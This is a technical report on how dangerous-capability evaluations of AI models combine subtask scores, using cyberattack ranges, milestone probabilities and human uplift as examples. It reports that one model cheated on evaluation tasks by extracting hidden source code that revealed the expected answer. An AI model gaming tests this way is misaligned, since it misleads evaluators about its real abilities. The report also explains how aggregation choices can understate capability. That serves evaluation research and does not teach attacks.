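Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how a system can fail. They put the failure they care about at the top and list below it the events that would cause it, joined by "and" or "or". For an inability argument, the event at the top is the failure of the attack. Suppose, as before, that an intruder can get in either by phishing or by exploiting a vulnerability, and suppose that both routes then require the intruder to move through the network to the computer that matters. The attack fails if either of these happens:

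- The intruder cannot move through the network (M).
- Both ways in fail:
  - Phishing fails because the intruder cannot write a convincing email (P) or cannot get past the login check (L).
  - Exploitation fails because the intruder cannot find a vulnerability (V) or cannot exploit it (E).

Four models that work alone and fail different steps show what happens to the all-must-pass rule.

| Steps the model fails | Can it complete the attack? | All-must-pass verdict |
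|---|---|---|
| M | No | Not capable |
| E | Yes, by phishing | Not capable |
| P and L | Yes, by exploiting a vulnerability | Not capable |
| P and E | No | Not capable |

The rule clears all four, although two of them can complete the attack. A k-of-n rule doesn't fix this, because the model that fails P and L and the model that fails P and E each pass three of the five subtasks, but only the first can complete the attack.

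The correct form of the weakest-link claim uses cut sets. A cut set is a smallest set of steps whose failure blocks every route, which means that a route would reopen if the model could do any one of them. This tree has five:

- M alone
- P and V
- P and E
- L and V
- L and E

A model working alone lacks the capability if it fails every step in at least one cut set. One failure is enough only when the cut set contains a single step, such as M. In the worked example, each step from S1 to S5 is a cut set by itself because nobody can bypass it. If there were a second way to do S3, the evaluator would have to show that the model failed at both ways.

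The same tree can also be used to show ability. A model can complete the attack if it can do either P, L and M or V, E and M. Passing P alone does not let it complete the attack, so an any-pass rule would raise a false alarm. Irregular's method, which compares a model with several sets of minimum requirements, has the same structure because meeting any one complete set is enough.

Each new route makes inability harder to show. If there were a third two-step route, the evaluator would need either a failure at M or a failure on each of the three routes. The analysis can also go wrong if the tree is missing a route, because a model could use that route to succeed despite failing every subtask in a supposed cut set. The safety case template from Goemans and colleagues deals with this partly by treating novel attacks separately and relying on monitoring to catch them.

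### Bottleneck assessments

Evaluators usually test only the steps in a tree that they expect to stop an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. Domain experts study past cases and identify technical, knowledge or practical barriers that it would be concerning for an AI system to overcome. Evaluators then choose subtasks as proxies for the ability to overcome those barriers, and set their difficulty by comparison with people of known skill. For example, if experts believe novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the assessment tests whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory protocols.

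Google DeepMind's framework for cyberattacks is more explicit about how to find the barriers. It covers seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown vulnerabilities, and divides each into stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The researchers chose these attacks because they are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. To find the costliest stages, they used records of real breaches and their timelines, reconstructed by Mandiant, Google's security firm. They also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical attacks. Discovering an unknown vulnerability, for example, can take months of expert research, so a model that automated part of the work could make such attacks much cheaper.

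The researchers then assembled 50 unpublished challenges that test the costly skills and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now well out of date. It solved 11. Its success rates on the bottleneck skills were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security, such as evading detection | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

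Google DeepMind judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Even an any-pass rule would give the same verdict if the pass mark for each skill were 50 per cent. The verdict would change if the any-pass rule applied to individual challenges, because the model solved one of the 12 challenges rated hard, a level that is difficult even for experienced practitioners.

In this framework, a bottleneck is a stage that is expensive for attackers, not necessarily one they cannot complete. If a model fails at that stage, the stage remains as expensive as before, and attackers who could already afford it can still continue. The failure is evidence that the model gives little uplift at that stage, but it does not show that the attack is impossible or that the model saves attackers no money at other stages.

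The Frontier Model Forum draws a stronger conclusion from failure. It says that if a model lacks one or more bottleneck abilities, developers can treat the risk without safeguards as low enough, because the barrier would remain even if everyone had the model. This applies the weakest-link argument to a selected list of steps. A common test is whether a novice using the model still performs well below experts on the key tasks. The forum acknowledges that this test assumes risk becomes unacceptable only when ability approaches expert level. If the model clears every bottleneck that experts can identify, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or move on to more demanding tests.

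An all-must-pass rule works only if every subtask on the list is a real bottleneck. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to prioritise abilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, that cover the hardest parts of the work, or that let attackers operate at a much larger scale. All three kinds belong in a good suite, but a failure means something different for each. A model that cannot help an attacker reach thousands of targets may still help them attack one, and an all-must-pass rule applied to the whole suite would clear that model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a model that fails to produce ideas for new biological threats, which experts agree are a bottleneck, could still help in ways that nobody tested.

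The forum also describes two alternatives to bottleneck assessment, which rest on different assumptions:

| Assessment | What evaluators do | Reassuring result | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's scores with those of an earlier model | The new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or similar to one made safe by safeguards it will share | General scores track dangerous ability |
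| Bottleneck | Test the abilities that experts think hold attackers back | The model lacks at least one of them | The attacker cannot get around the missing ability |
| Threat simulation | Have people or the model attempt a large part of the activity, with a control group where people take part | The model adds little or nothing to the chance of success | The simulation resembles the real activity |

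If a developer had already judged Model A safe and compared the two models by their plain means, Model B would look safe too, because its mean is 0.43 and Model A's is 0.72. Comparing them on each subtask would show that Model B is far better at S3. A bottleneck assessment built around the actor would test only S3, which Model B passes and Model A fails.

A threat simulation does not depend on picking the right bottleneck, but it is expensive and not fully realistic, because participants may be given a laboratory, materials and a clear goal that a real attacker would have to find. The forum therefore describes a sequence of tests. Developers start with comparisons, which take days, and then run bottleneck tests, which take up to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold. If no bottleneck remains, they simulate the threat. The forum says these kinds of test often overlap in practice.

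### Pass rules in medical examinations

Medical educators have spent decades comparing rules that let high scores make up for low ones with rules that don't. In a common practical exam, the OSCE, candidates perform a clinical task at each of a series of stations. Many schools require an overall mark and also a minimum number of stations passed, such as 11 out of 16. The minimum is meant to stop candidates from passing because they did very well at a few stations (Homer and Russell, 2021, *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*). Some exams have a single "killer station" that every candidate must pass, which is hard to justify because one result is too unreliable to decide the outcome. Some licensing exams require candidates to pass one item, or a small set of items, as well as the exam as a whole (*An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, 2017).

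The choice of rule can greatly change the result. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes a test of 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations. Nine passed when they needed only the overall mark, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. Only one passed all eight. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes the mixed rule used in the Korean medical licensing exam, which requires at least 60 per cent overall and at least 40 per cent in every subject. Model A would fail this rule because of its S3 score, and Model B would miss both minimums, so an evaluator who used the rule would clear both models.

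Counting passes is also less reliable than adding up marks, as Homer and Russell note, because turning a mark into a pass or a fail throws away information. Onishi, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules*, studied a Japanese certification exam for primary care doctors. Fully compensatory scoring had a reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean that scores contained no random error. They concluded that requiring a pass on each of several components may make scoring much less reliable. How often such rules give the wrong verdict on an AI model depends on the pass marks and the number of attempts.

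Medical schools accept this loss of reliability because they worry more about passing an unqualified student than failing a qualified one. As *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* describes, the first error could endanger patients, while the second takes up the student's time and makes extra work for the school. Extra hurdles reduce the first error and increase the second. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the model that passes is the dangerous one, so the same hurdles produce fewer false alarms and more false verdicts of inability, the reverse of what a cautious evaluator would want.

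Homer and Russell suspect that exam designers like to require a minimum number of passed stations partly because they doubt their own exams. A plan for the exam may leave out important skills, and marking schemes can miss what a good performance looks like. Requiring more passes reassures the designers. AI evaluators have similar doubts about their subtasks, but those doubts should lead them to require fewer passes. If a test may be unfair to the model, requiring it to pass more such tests before raising an alarm makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

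One method from medical exams carries over more directly. Homer and Russell object to fixing in advance how many stations a candidate must pass, since exams vary in difficulty. One of their alternatives is to plot the number of stations each candidate passed against their total mark and read off the number that corresponds to the overall pass mark. In their example, that number is ten. AI evaluators could do something similar with human baselines by checking how many subtasks people at the threshold level of skill usually pass. This would give a reason for the choice of k, but it still would not distinguish S3 from the other steps.

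### A comparison of rules for grading audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, compare aggregation rules for grading the independence of AI agent audits, not dangerous capabilities. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on how far the auditor avoids sharing models and tools with the system under audit, and on how hard the evidence would be to falsify. They take the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade, arguing that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to corrupt only one of the three things graded.

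One analysis covered all 64 combinations of grades. For each combination, it calculated how likely an audit with those grades would be to find and report a fault of the kind it was worst at catching, then compared that likelihood with the score each rule would give.

| Rule | Combinations where it overstates assurance | Combinations where it understates assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
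| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Credit only for top grades on all three | 0% | 35.9% |

A weighted sum did about as badly as the mean, overstating assurance in 90.6 per cent of combinations. These percentages come from a mathematical model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. The minimum was no better than the mean at ranking audits from worst to best, but it overstated assurance much less often.

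Taking the minimum is cautious in an audit, where a high grade is reassuring, but optimistic in a capability evaluation, where a high score is worrying. The mean of the subtask scores can be too high or too low, depending on how the steps fit together. Both settings involve an adversary who chooses where to attack. An adversary looks for the weakest of the audited safeguards, but in a cyberattack they look for the easiest route, so the evaluator has to take the lowest step score within each route and then the highest of those scores across routes.

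Ghanem and Al-Bander raise another problem that applies to both settings. Taking a minimum across different scales makes sense only if equal scores mean roughly the same thing on each. Splitting one level of a scale into two could change the overall grade without any change in the audit. Success rates on subtasks have the same problem because they depend on how hard the evaluator made each test. Suppose an easier test of S3 raised Model A's score from 0.10 to 0.35. Model A's minimum would then be higher than Model B's 0.30, although neither model had changed.

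## Multiplying step success rates into an end-to-end probability

Pass or fail results don't show how often the model succeeds at each step. Model A fails S3 under any pass mark above 0.10, but an attacker who can keep trying may need it to work only once. When every step in a chain is necessary, evaluators can multiply the steps' success rates to estimate the chance of end-to-end success, which means completing the whole task in one run from the start.

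### The milestone method

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in 2024 for tasks that models complete too rarely for evaluators to measure the rate directly. Evaluators choose several milestones, which are intermediate points that the model has to reach in a fixed order. They start the model at each milestone with the earlier work already done, run it many times and record how often it reaches the next one. Then they multiply the rates:

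$$P(\text{whole task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

M₁ to Mₙ are the milestones, and the vertical bar means "given that the model has already reached".

To test a milestone separately, evaluators have to supply the work that comes before it. Phuong's group used human-written "golden" solutions. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, instead drew starting points at random from the model's own successful runs at the previous milestone. A golden solution lets evaluators test a late milestone even if the model never gets that far alone, but the model then continues from work that it might never have produced.

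In the worked example, Model A's chance of completing the activity in one attempt is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.80, or 5.8 per cent. Model B's is 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.8 per cent. An attacker can try more than once, however. If complete attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Over 50 attempts, this is about 95 per cent for Model A and 32 per cent for Model B. Model A needs 12 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and Model B needs 90. These figures are for a model working alone, without any contribution from the attacker.

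The method's main advantage is precision. An evaluator who made 100 complete attempts with Model B would have about a 46 per cent chance of seeing no successes. Making 100 runs at each step instead takes about the same amount of work if the steps are similar in length, because each run covers only a fifth of the task. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its random error, falls from 0.87 percentage points to 0.24. The true rate is only 0.77 per cent, so the larger error would make the estimate close to useless. Højmark and colleagues prove that the product never varies more than the direct estimate when both use the same number of samples, provided that the milestones are necessary.

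### Solutions that bypass the milestones

Højmark's group also tested the method on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The tasks involved using a terminal, running Python code and solving logic and maths problems. The group chose tasks in which each part depends on the result of the one before, since these suit the method best. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted some of the easier ones. The researchers made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs at each milestone, then compared the product of the milestone success rates with the share of complete runs that succeeded.

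They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. The product was then a good estimate, and the true rate fell outside its 97.5 per cent confidence interval for only one task. Under the other grading, only the final answer counted, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. Here the method consistently underestimated success, because models reached the right answer without passing through the milestones in the expected order.

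Expert best-of-N, another of Phuong's methods, in which a person picks among the model's proposed actions, came out too low on every task.

An attacker cares about the final result, so grading that counts only the final answer is what matters for a threshold determination. The error is also dangerous because it makes a false verdict of inability more likely. The product gives the probability of success by one route in the fault tree above, and the overall chance of success is at least as high. Suppose Model A could get around S3 30 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the activity that way would be 17 per cent, but an evaluator whose milestones included only the original S3 would report 5.8 per cent.

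The models in this experiment are old, but the cause of the error doesn't depend on which models were tested. A more capable model should find more ways around the expected steps. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where a programmer could start with any of several bugs, so any fixed order of milestones is arbitrary. They expect the problem to grow with task complexity.

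Counting every correct final answer as a success can also credit cheating. In June, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on its tasks. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50 per cent time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gives an estimate above 270 hours, far more than METR's tasks can reliably measure. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to decide which unexpected solutions would also work outside the test. A different way into a network would probably work in a real attack, but reading the answer from the evaluator's files would not, although the skill needed to find those files might carry over.

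### What a failed attempt costs

The calculation for 50 attempts assumes that each one starts from scratch, so a model that fails at S5 goes back to S1. A real attacker might not have to start over. An intruder who has stolen a password can usually keep using it until someone notices, but someone whose laboratory culture is contaminated may have to begin again.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October preprint, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out how much this matters. They model a task as a chain of k milestones and count each try at a milestone as one attempt. They compare two extreme cases. Under full reset, any failure sends the model back to the beginning, so it must pass all k milestones in a row. Under full retention, the model keeps every milestone it has passed, and a failure uses up only one attempt.

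Suppose that the model passes each milestone with probability p and has B attempts in total. Under full reset, an unbroken run of k successes has probability pᵏ and could begin at roughly B different points, so the chance of completing the task is approximately:

$$Bp^k$$

Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are roughly Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and the chance becomes:

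$$\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

Both approximations require many attempts, a small p and a small resulting risk. With four milestones, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 at each, and 100 attempts, the chance of completion is about 1 in 10 billion under full reset and 4 in a million under full retention. In many real activities, progress would survive some failures but not others. The preprint covers these cases by dividing the chain into segments, so that a failure erases only progress within the current segment.

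Full retention also requires far more testing than full reset. To show with 97.5 per cent confidence that a model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 tests without a success under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. The required number of tests grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of attacker attempts under full reset, and in proportion to it under full retention.

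Yanambaka Venkata's group then applied the theory to results from Phuong's group, which had tested two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The preprint uses these forty failures to find how many attempts a model could make before the risk of completion might exceed 1 per cent.

The calculation covers every set of milestone success rates that forty failures cannot rule out at 97.5 per cent confidence. Among these sets, the chance of a complete run is highest when the model succeeds 8.8 per cent of the time at every milestone. A model with these rates would fail all forty tests 2.5 per cent of the time, so the tests can't quite rule it out. Its chance of passing all four milestones in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 166 complete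 runs is just under 1 per cent.

| What a failure erases | Attempts within which the risk stays at or below 1% |
|---|---|
| All progress | 185 tries at single milestones, or 166 complete runs |
| Nothing | 10 tries at single milestones |

The figure of 185 relies on a computer-assisted proof, and a simpler argument on paper gives 169. With either figure, the same forty failures support a claim about well over a hundred attempts when progress does not last, but only ten when it does. An attacker with several weeks would easily make more than ten attempts, so this record hardly supports an inability argument for an activity in which progress lasts.

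Retained progress also changes how the two models in the worked example compare. Under full retention, a step with success rate p takes 1/p tries on average, so the average total number of tries is the sum of 1/p over the five steps.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one complete attempt succeeds | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Average tries at single steps before completion, full reset | 51 | 195 |
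| Average tries at single steps before completion, full retention | 14.6 | 14.4 |

Model B needs almost four times as many tries as Model A under full reset, but about the same number under full retention, where Model A uses ten tries on S3 and Model B uses about thirteen on its four weak steps. The product of the step success rates is the probability of an unbroken run, so it is the wrong number for comparing the models if the attacker doesn't need an unbroken run.

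All of the preprint's guarantees depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rates evaluators measure from prepared starting points are at least as high as the model's rates in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. Testing from prepared starting points cannot check this. The assumption fails if the model reaches states that are easier to continue from than the prepared ones, or if it learns from its failures. The chain must also have no alternative routes and no milestones that the model can skip, the condition that caused trouble in the experiment with GPT-4o. The figures of 185 and 10 are therefore calculations about an old record that hold only under these conditions, and the preprint presents them that way.

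### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has two steps, and the model always passes both if the target runs software it handles well and always fails both otherwise. One target in ten runs such software. An evaluator who tests each step on a fresh selection of targets finds a success rate of 10 per cent for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1 per cent, but the model completes the attack on 10 per cent of targets. In the general form given by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a cause shared by both steps is present with probability r, so the chance of completing both is r, but multiplying gives r².

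The error is in the second factor, not the multiplication formula. That factor should be the model's success rate at step two among the attempts that passed step one, which is 100 per cent in this example. The evaluator instead measured the success rate across all targets. Starting step two from the model's own successful runs avoids the mistake, because those runs exist only for targets with the familiar software. Starting from golden solutions for randomly chosen targets reintroduces it.

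If the evaluator has measured the step rates separately in this way, the true end-to-end rate can be anywhere up to the lowest of them, which is 10 per cent for Model A and 30 per cent for Model B. Strong enough correlation between the steps could therefore put Model B ahead, although its product is less than a seventh of Model A's. The minimum score from the previous section is thus useful as an upper limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds.

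The upper bound from forty failures and no successes is just as sensitive to whether the steps are independent. If they are, the bound on the chance of a complete run is about 1 in 16,600. If a single shared cause could drive all four milestones, the bound is almost 9 per cent.

Correlation between repeated attempts has the opposite effect. In the two-step example, retrying on the same target doesn't help because the software stays the same, so the chance of completing the attack remains 10 per cent however often the model tries. An evaluator who assumed independent attempts and full retention would calculate 1 per cent after two tries, 11 per cent after six and close to 100 per cent in the long run, which is too low at first and too high later. Model A's 95 per cent over 50 attempts likewise holds only if whatever defeats the first attempt doesn't also defeat the other 49. Repeated attempts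 help an attacker who can switch targets more than one who must break into a particular company.

Multiplying separately measured rates is common outside capability testing too. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents use more powerful tools than a job requires. In one stage, the model chose a skill, a written set of instructions for a type of task, from a library. In the other, the evaluators assigned it a skill and it chose tools. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, made exactly the right choice 54.8 per cent of the time in the first stage and 26.1 per cent in the second. The paper gives the model's end-to-end success rate as 14.3 per cent, the product of the two. But the stages used separate sets of 600 and 1,543 requests, and in the second stage the model didn't continue from its own earlier choice. If vaguely worded requests cause errors at both stages, the true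 rate is probably higher than 14.3 per cent.

### Partial progress and complete runs

Evaluators can avoid multiplication by running the whole task, but they then have to decide whether a run that completes most of it should get partial credit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

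Mythos Preview completed 69 per cent of the steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 50 per cent, which suggests a moderate improvement. But Mythos Preview completed every step in 30 per cent of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in none. An evaluator who set the danger threshold at an average of 75 per cent of the steps would have cleared Mythos Preview, even though it took over the whole network in three runs out of ten. The average also combines complete runs with much shorter ones. If three runs reached step 32 and the overall average was 22, the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

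Which measure to use depends on the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber includes the ability to automate whole operations, and complete runs are direct evidence of that. A 30 per cent completion rate is enough for an attacker who can try again, since at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 76 per cent of the time. Average progress is a poor basis for the verdict but a good early warning, because it can distinguish a model that stops at step 3 from one that stops at step 30 even while every model's completion rate is zero. Partial progress also matters when a person can take over from the model partway through.

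Once a model starts completing runs, small gains in its success rate per step can raise its completion rate quickly. If a model succeeds at each of 32 independent steps 96 per cent of the time and cannot retry, it completes 27 per cent of its runs. At 98 per cent per step, it completes 52 per cent. A month after the first report, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With ten runs each, luck may explain part of the difference between the two versions. However, the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and expected performance to keep improving beyond that.

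You often can't tell from a failed complete run which ability was missing. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on operational technology, the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed it. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Starting the model at a milestone beyond the IT section would have tested that skill directly.

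The main task in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) required a model to find a value on a network, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value again. Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs failed before the model ever saw the value, and the runs that did see it usually succeeded, so what looked like poor memory was often a failure to find the value. A hint about how to tell two kinds of network service apart raised the share of runs that found the value to 95.4 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for an equally long message with no useful content. With the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and finding the value no longer reliably predicted success. Milestones designed around the point where an older model got stuck could therefore test the wrong step for its successor.

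Models can also do better on separate tasks than on whole attacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It matched Opus 4.6, then about four months old, on short tasks that test single skills, but only matched Opus 4.5, a model three months older, on the ranges. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a plan over a long attack. Multiplying scores on separate tasks would miss the second weakness and make the model look more capable than it is, the opposite of the error that Højmark's group found.

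Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* contains a similar contrast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent on scenarios that require a full attack. Some of the gap arises because the first figure counts a challenge as solved after a single success, while the second averages over attempts.

AISI's hardest range so far has no list of steps to count. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker to follow. The models had to find their own way to administrative control of the research part of the network, so nobody could have set milestones in advance without knowing how the attack would go. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity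 simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

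A configuration error also changed the planned starting point by giving the models access to internal systems, though no login credentials. In effect, the test began after the intruder had got in. The perfect record is therefore evidence about the later part of an attack, and the test did not measure the chance of getting in. Mathur reports that AISI will test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

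## Human help with the step the model fails

AISI's hacking ranges and the milestone calculations measure a model working alone. When a human attacker does some of the steps, the relevant figure is the chance that the two succeed together, and the model's own end-to-end success rate can be a poor guide to it.

### Two ways to fill a gap

A person can do the step that the model fails. Model A completes the activity in 5.8 per cent of attempts, mainly because it succeeds at S3 only one time in ten. Suppose a specialist who always succeeds at S3 does that step for the model. The other four rates multiply to 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, so the chance of completion rises to 58 per cent. An all-must-pass rule clears Model A because it fails S3, even though the specialist's help makes completion ten times as likely. The same help raises Model B's chance only from 0.77 to 0.81 per cent.

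The model can also do the step that the person can't. The actor working alone completes the activity with probability 0.90⁴ × 0.05, or 3.3 per cent. Now suppose that the actor has a model and that whichever of the two is better at a step always does it. If aₖ is the actor's success rate at step k and mₖ is the model's, the chance of completion is:

$$P = \max(a_1, m_1) \times \max(a_2, m_2) \times \dots \times \max(a_5, m_5)$$

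With Model A, the actor uses the model for S1 and S3, does S4 and S5 alone, and can do S2 with or without the model. The chance of success is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 6.9 per cent. With Model B, the actor uses the model only for S3, and the chance is 0.90⁴ × 0.95, or 62 per cent. Compared with working alone, Model A roughly doubles the actor's chance and Model B multiplies it by 19. Model B has the lower average and the lower end-to-end rate, so an evaluator who ranked the models by either number would wrongly judge Model A more dangerous.

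### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats the steps as independent. It also treats handing work over as free, although a model that picks up a specialist's result has to make sense of it first, and a person who receives a model's result has to know what to do with it. The boldest assumption is that the actor always knows which of the two is better at a step. The actor's chances under other ways of dividing the work are quite different:

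| How the actor divides the work | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two does each step | 6.9% | 62% |
| A coin toss decides who does each step | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| The model does every step | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Both try each step, and one success is enough | 14% | 71% |

Most of Model B's danger disappears if the actor can't tell which steps it is useful for. The last row shows that the actor can do even better than by always choosing the better option for each step. If a failed attempt doesn't set the actor back, and the model and the actor fail independently, trying both succeeds more often.

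Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, give some idea of how well people choose in practice. They gave biology questions and computer-based tasks to 57 novices, some with access to several language models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, so the ratio of accuracies is smaller. But the models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the scores were 61 and 42 per cent.

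Anyone who always picked the better of their own answer and the model's would score at least as well as the model, so these gaps measure how far the novices fell short of that. Novices may now have less reason to reject a model's answer, since newer models are stronger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28 per cent, while the latest models alone score between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

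The gap doesn't appear on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the assisted novices scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent. People may add something on open-ended questions, or a few of them may have found answers online, a problem that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Only ten people answered all the written questions, so one or two unusually good or bad users could have moved these scores.

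Perfect choice is a reasonable starting assumption for an inability argument because it is cautious, but it poorly predicts what a particular novice will manage.

### Measuring help during a test

Evaluators can measure the effect of help more directly by supplying it, most simply as a completed step. The milestone method already starts a model from work that someone else has done, so the same runs show how much a finished step helps. Giving Model A a finished S3 raises its chance of completing the whole task to 58 per cent, while giving it any other single step leaves it at 7.3 per cent or below. For Model B, one finished step raises the chance to 2.6 per cent at most, and the model reaches 95 per cent only when given all four of its weak steps. An evaluator could report the least help that gets a model past some completion rate, which is one step for Model A and four for Model B, and then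 check whether a given attacker could supply that help.

A hint, such as the one Shao and colleagues gave, is a smaller unit of help, but whoever writes it usually knows the solution. The hinted score is too high for a real attacker who doesn't know the solution, and too low for one who knows things about the target that the evaluator doesn't.

The expert best-of-N method tries to put a number on the help. Phuong's group proposed it for tasks that a model can't complete even in pieces. Each time the model has to act, it produces several possible next messages, called completions, which the evaluators sort from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that looks like progress. The further down the expert goes, the more information the expert has supplied, and the method charges for it. Picking the i-th completion costs

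$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big) \text{ bits}$$

The formula comes from information theory, where naming an item that has probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The method assigns probability 1/(i(i+1)) to the i-th completion. This equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so the probabilities over a long list add up to 1. The first completion costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the sixteenth 8.1. To estimate how often the model would have succeeded without the expert, the method turns the bits back into probabilities and multiplies them over all the choices in a run:

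$$P(\text{whole task}) \approx \frac{1}{i_1(i_1+1)} \times \frac{1}{i_2(i_2+1)} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{i_k(i_k+1)}$$

Højmark and colleagues tried this on their ten tasks, with 16 completions at each choice and three guided runs per task. The estimates were far too low. They also bore little relation to how hard the tasks were, as half of them show:

| Task | Right final answer in unaided runs | Expert best-of-N estimate |
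|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it and modify it again | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 5.0% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 0.4% |

The model almost always got the freon task right and nearly always failed the program task, but the method rated it more likely to succeed at the program task.

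The main cause is that the method counts at least one bit of help, which halves the estimated probability, even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion. Højmark's group view the method as a form of importance sampling, in which one samples from a convenient distribution and then corrects with a weight. If almost any completion would make progress, the correct weight is close to 1, but the method never uses a weight above one half. The doubling task has eight stages, and one bit for each gives 1 in 256, or 0.4 per cent, which matches the estimate in the table. Similarly, even if Model A needed only one message for each of its four strong steps, the method would put its chance of completing them at no more than 1 in 16, although the true figure is 58 per cent.

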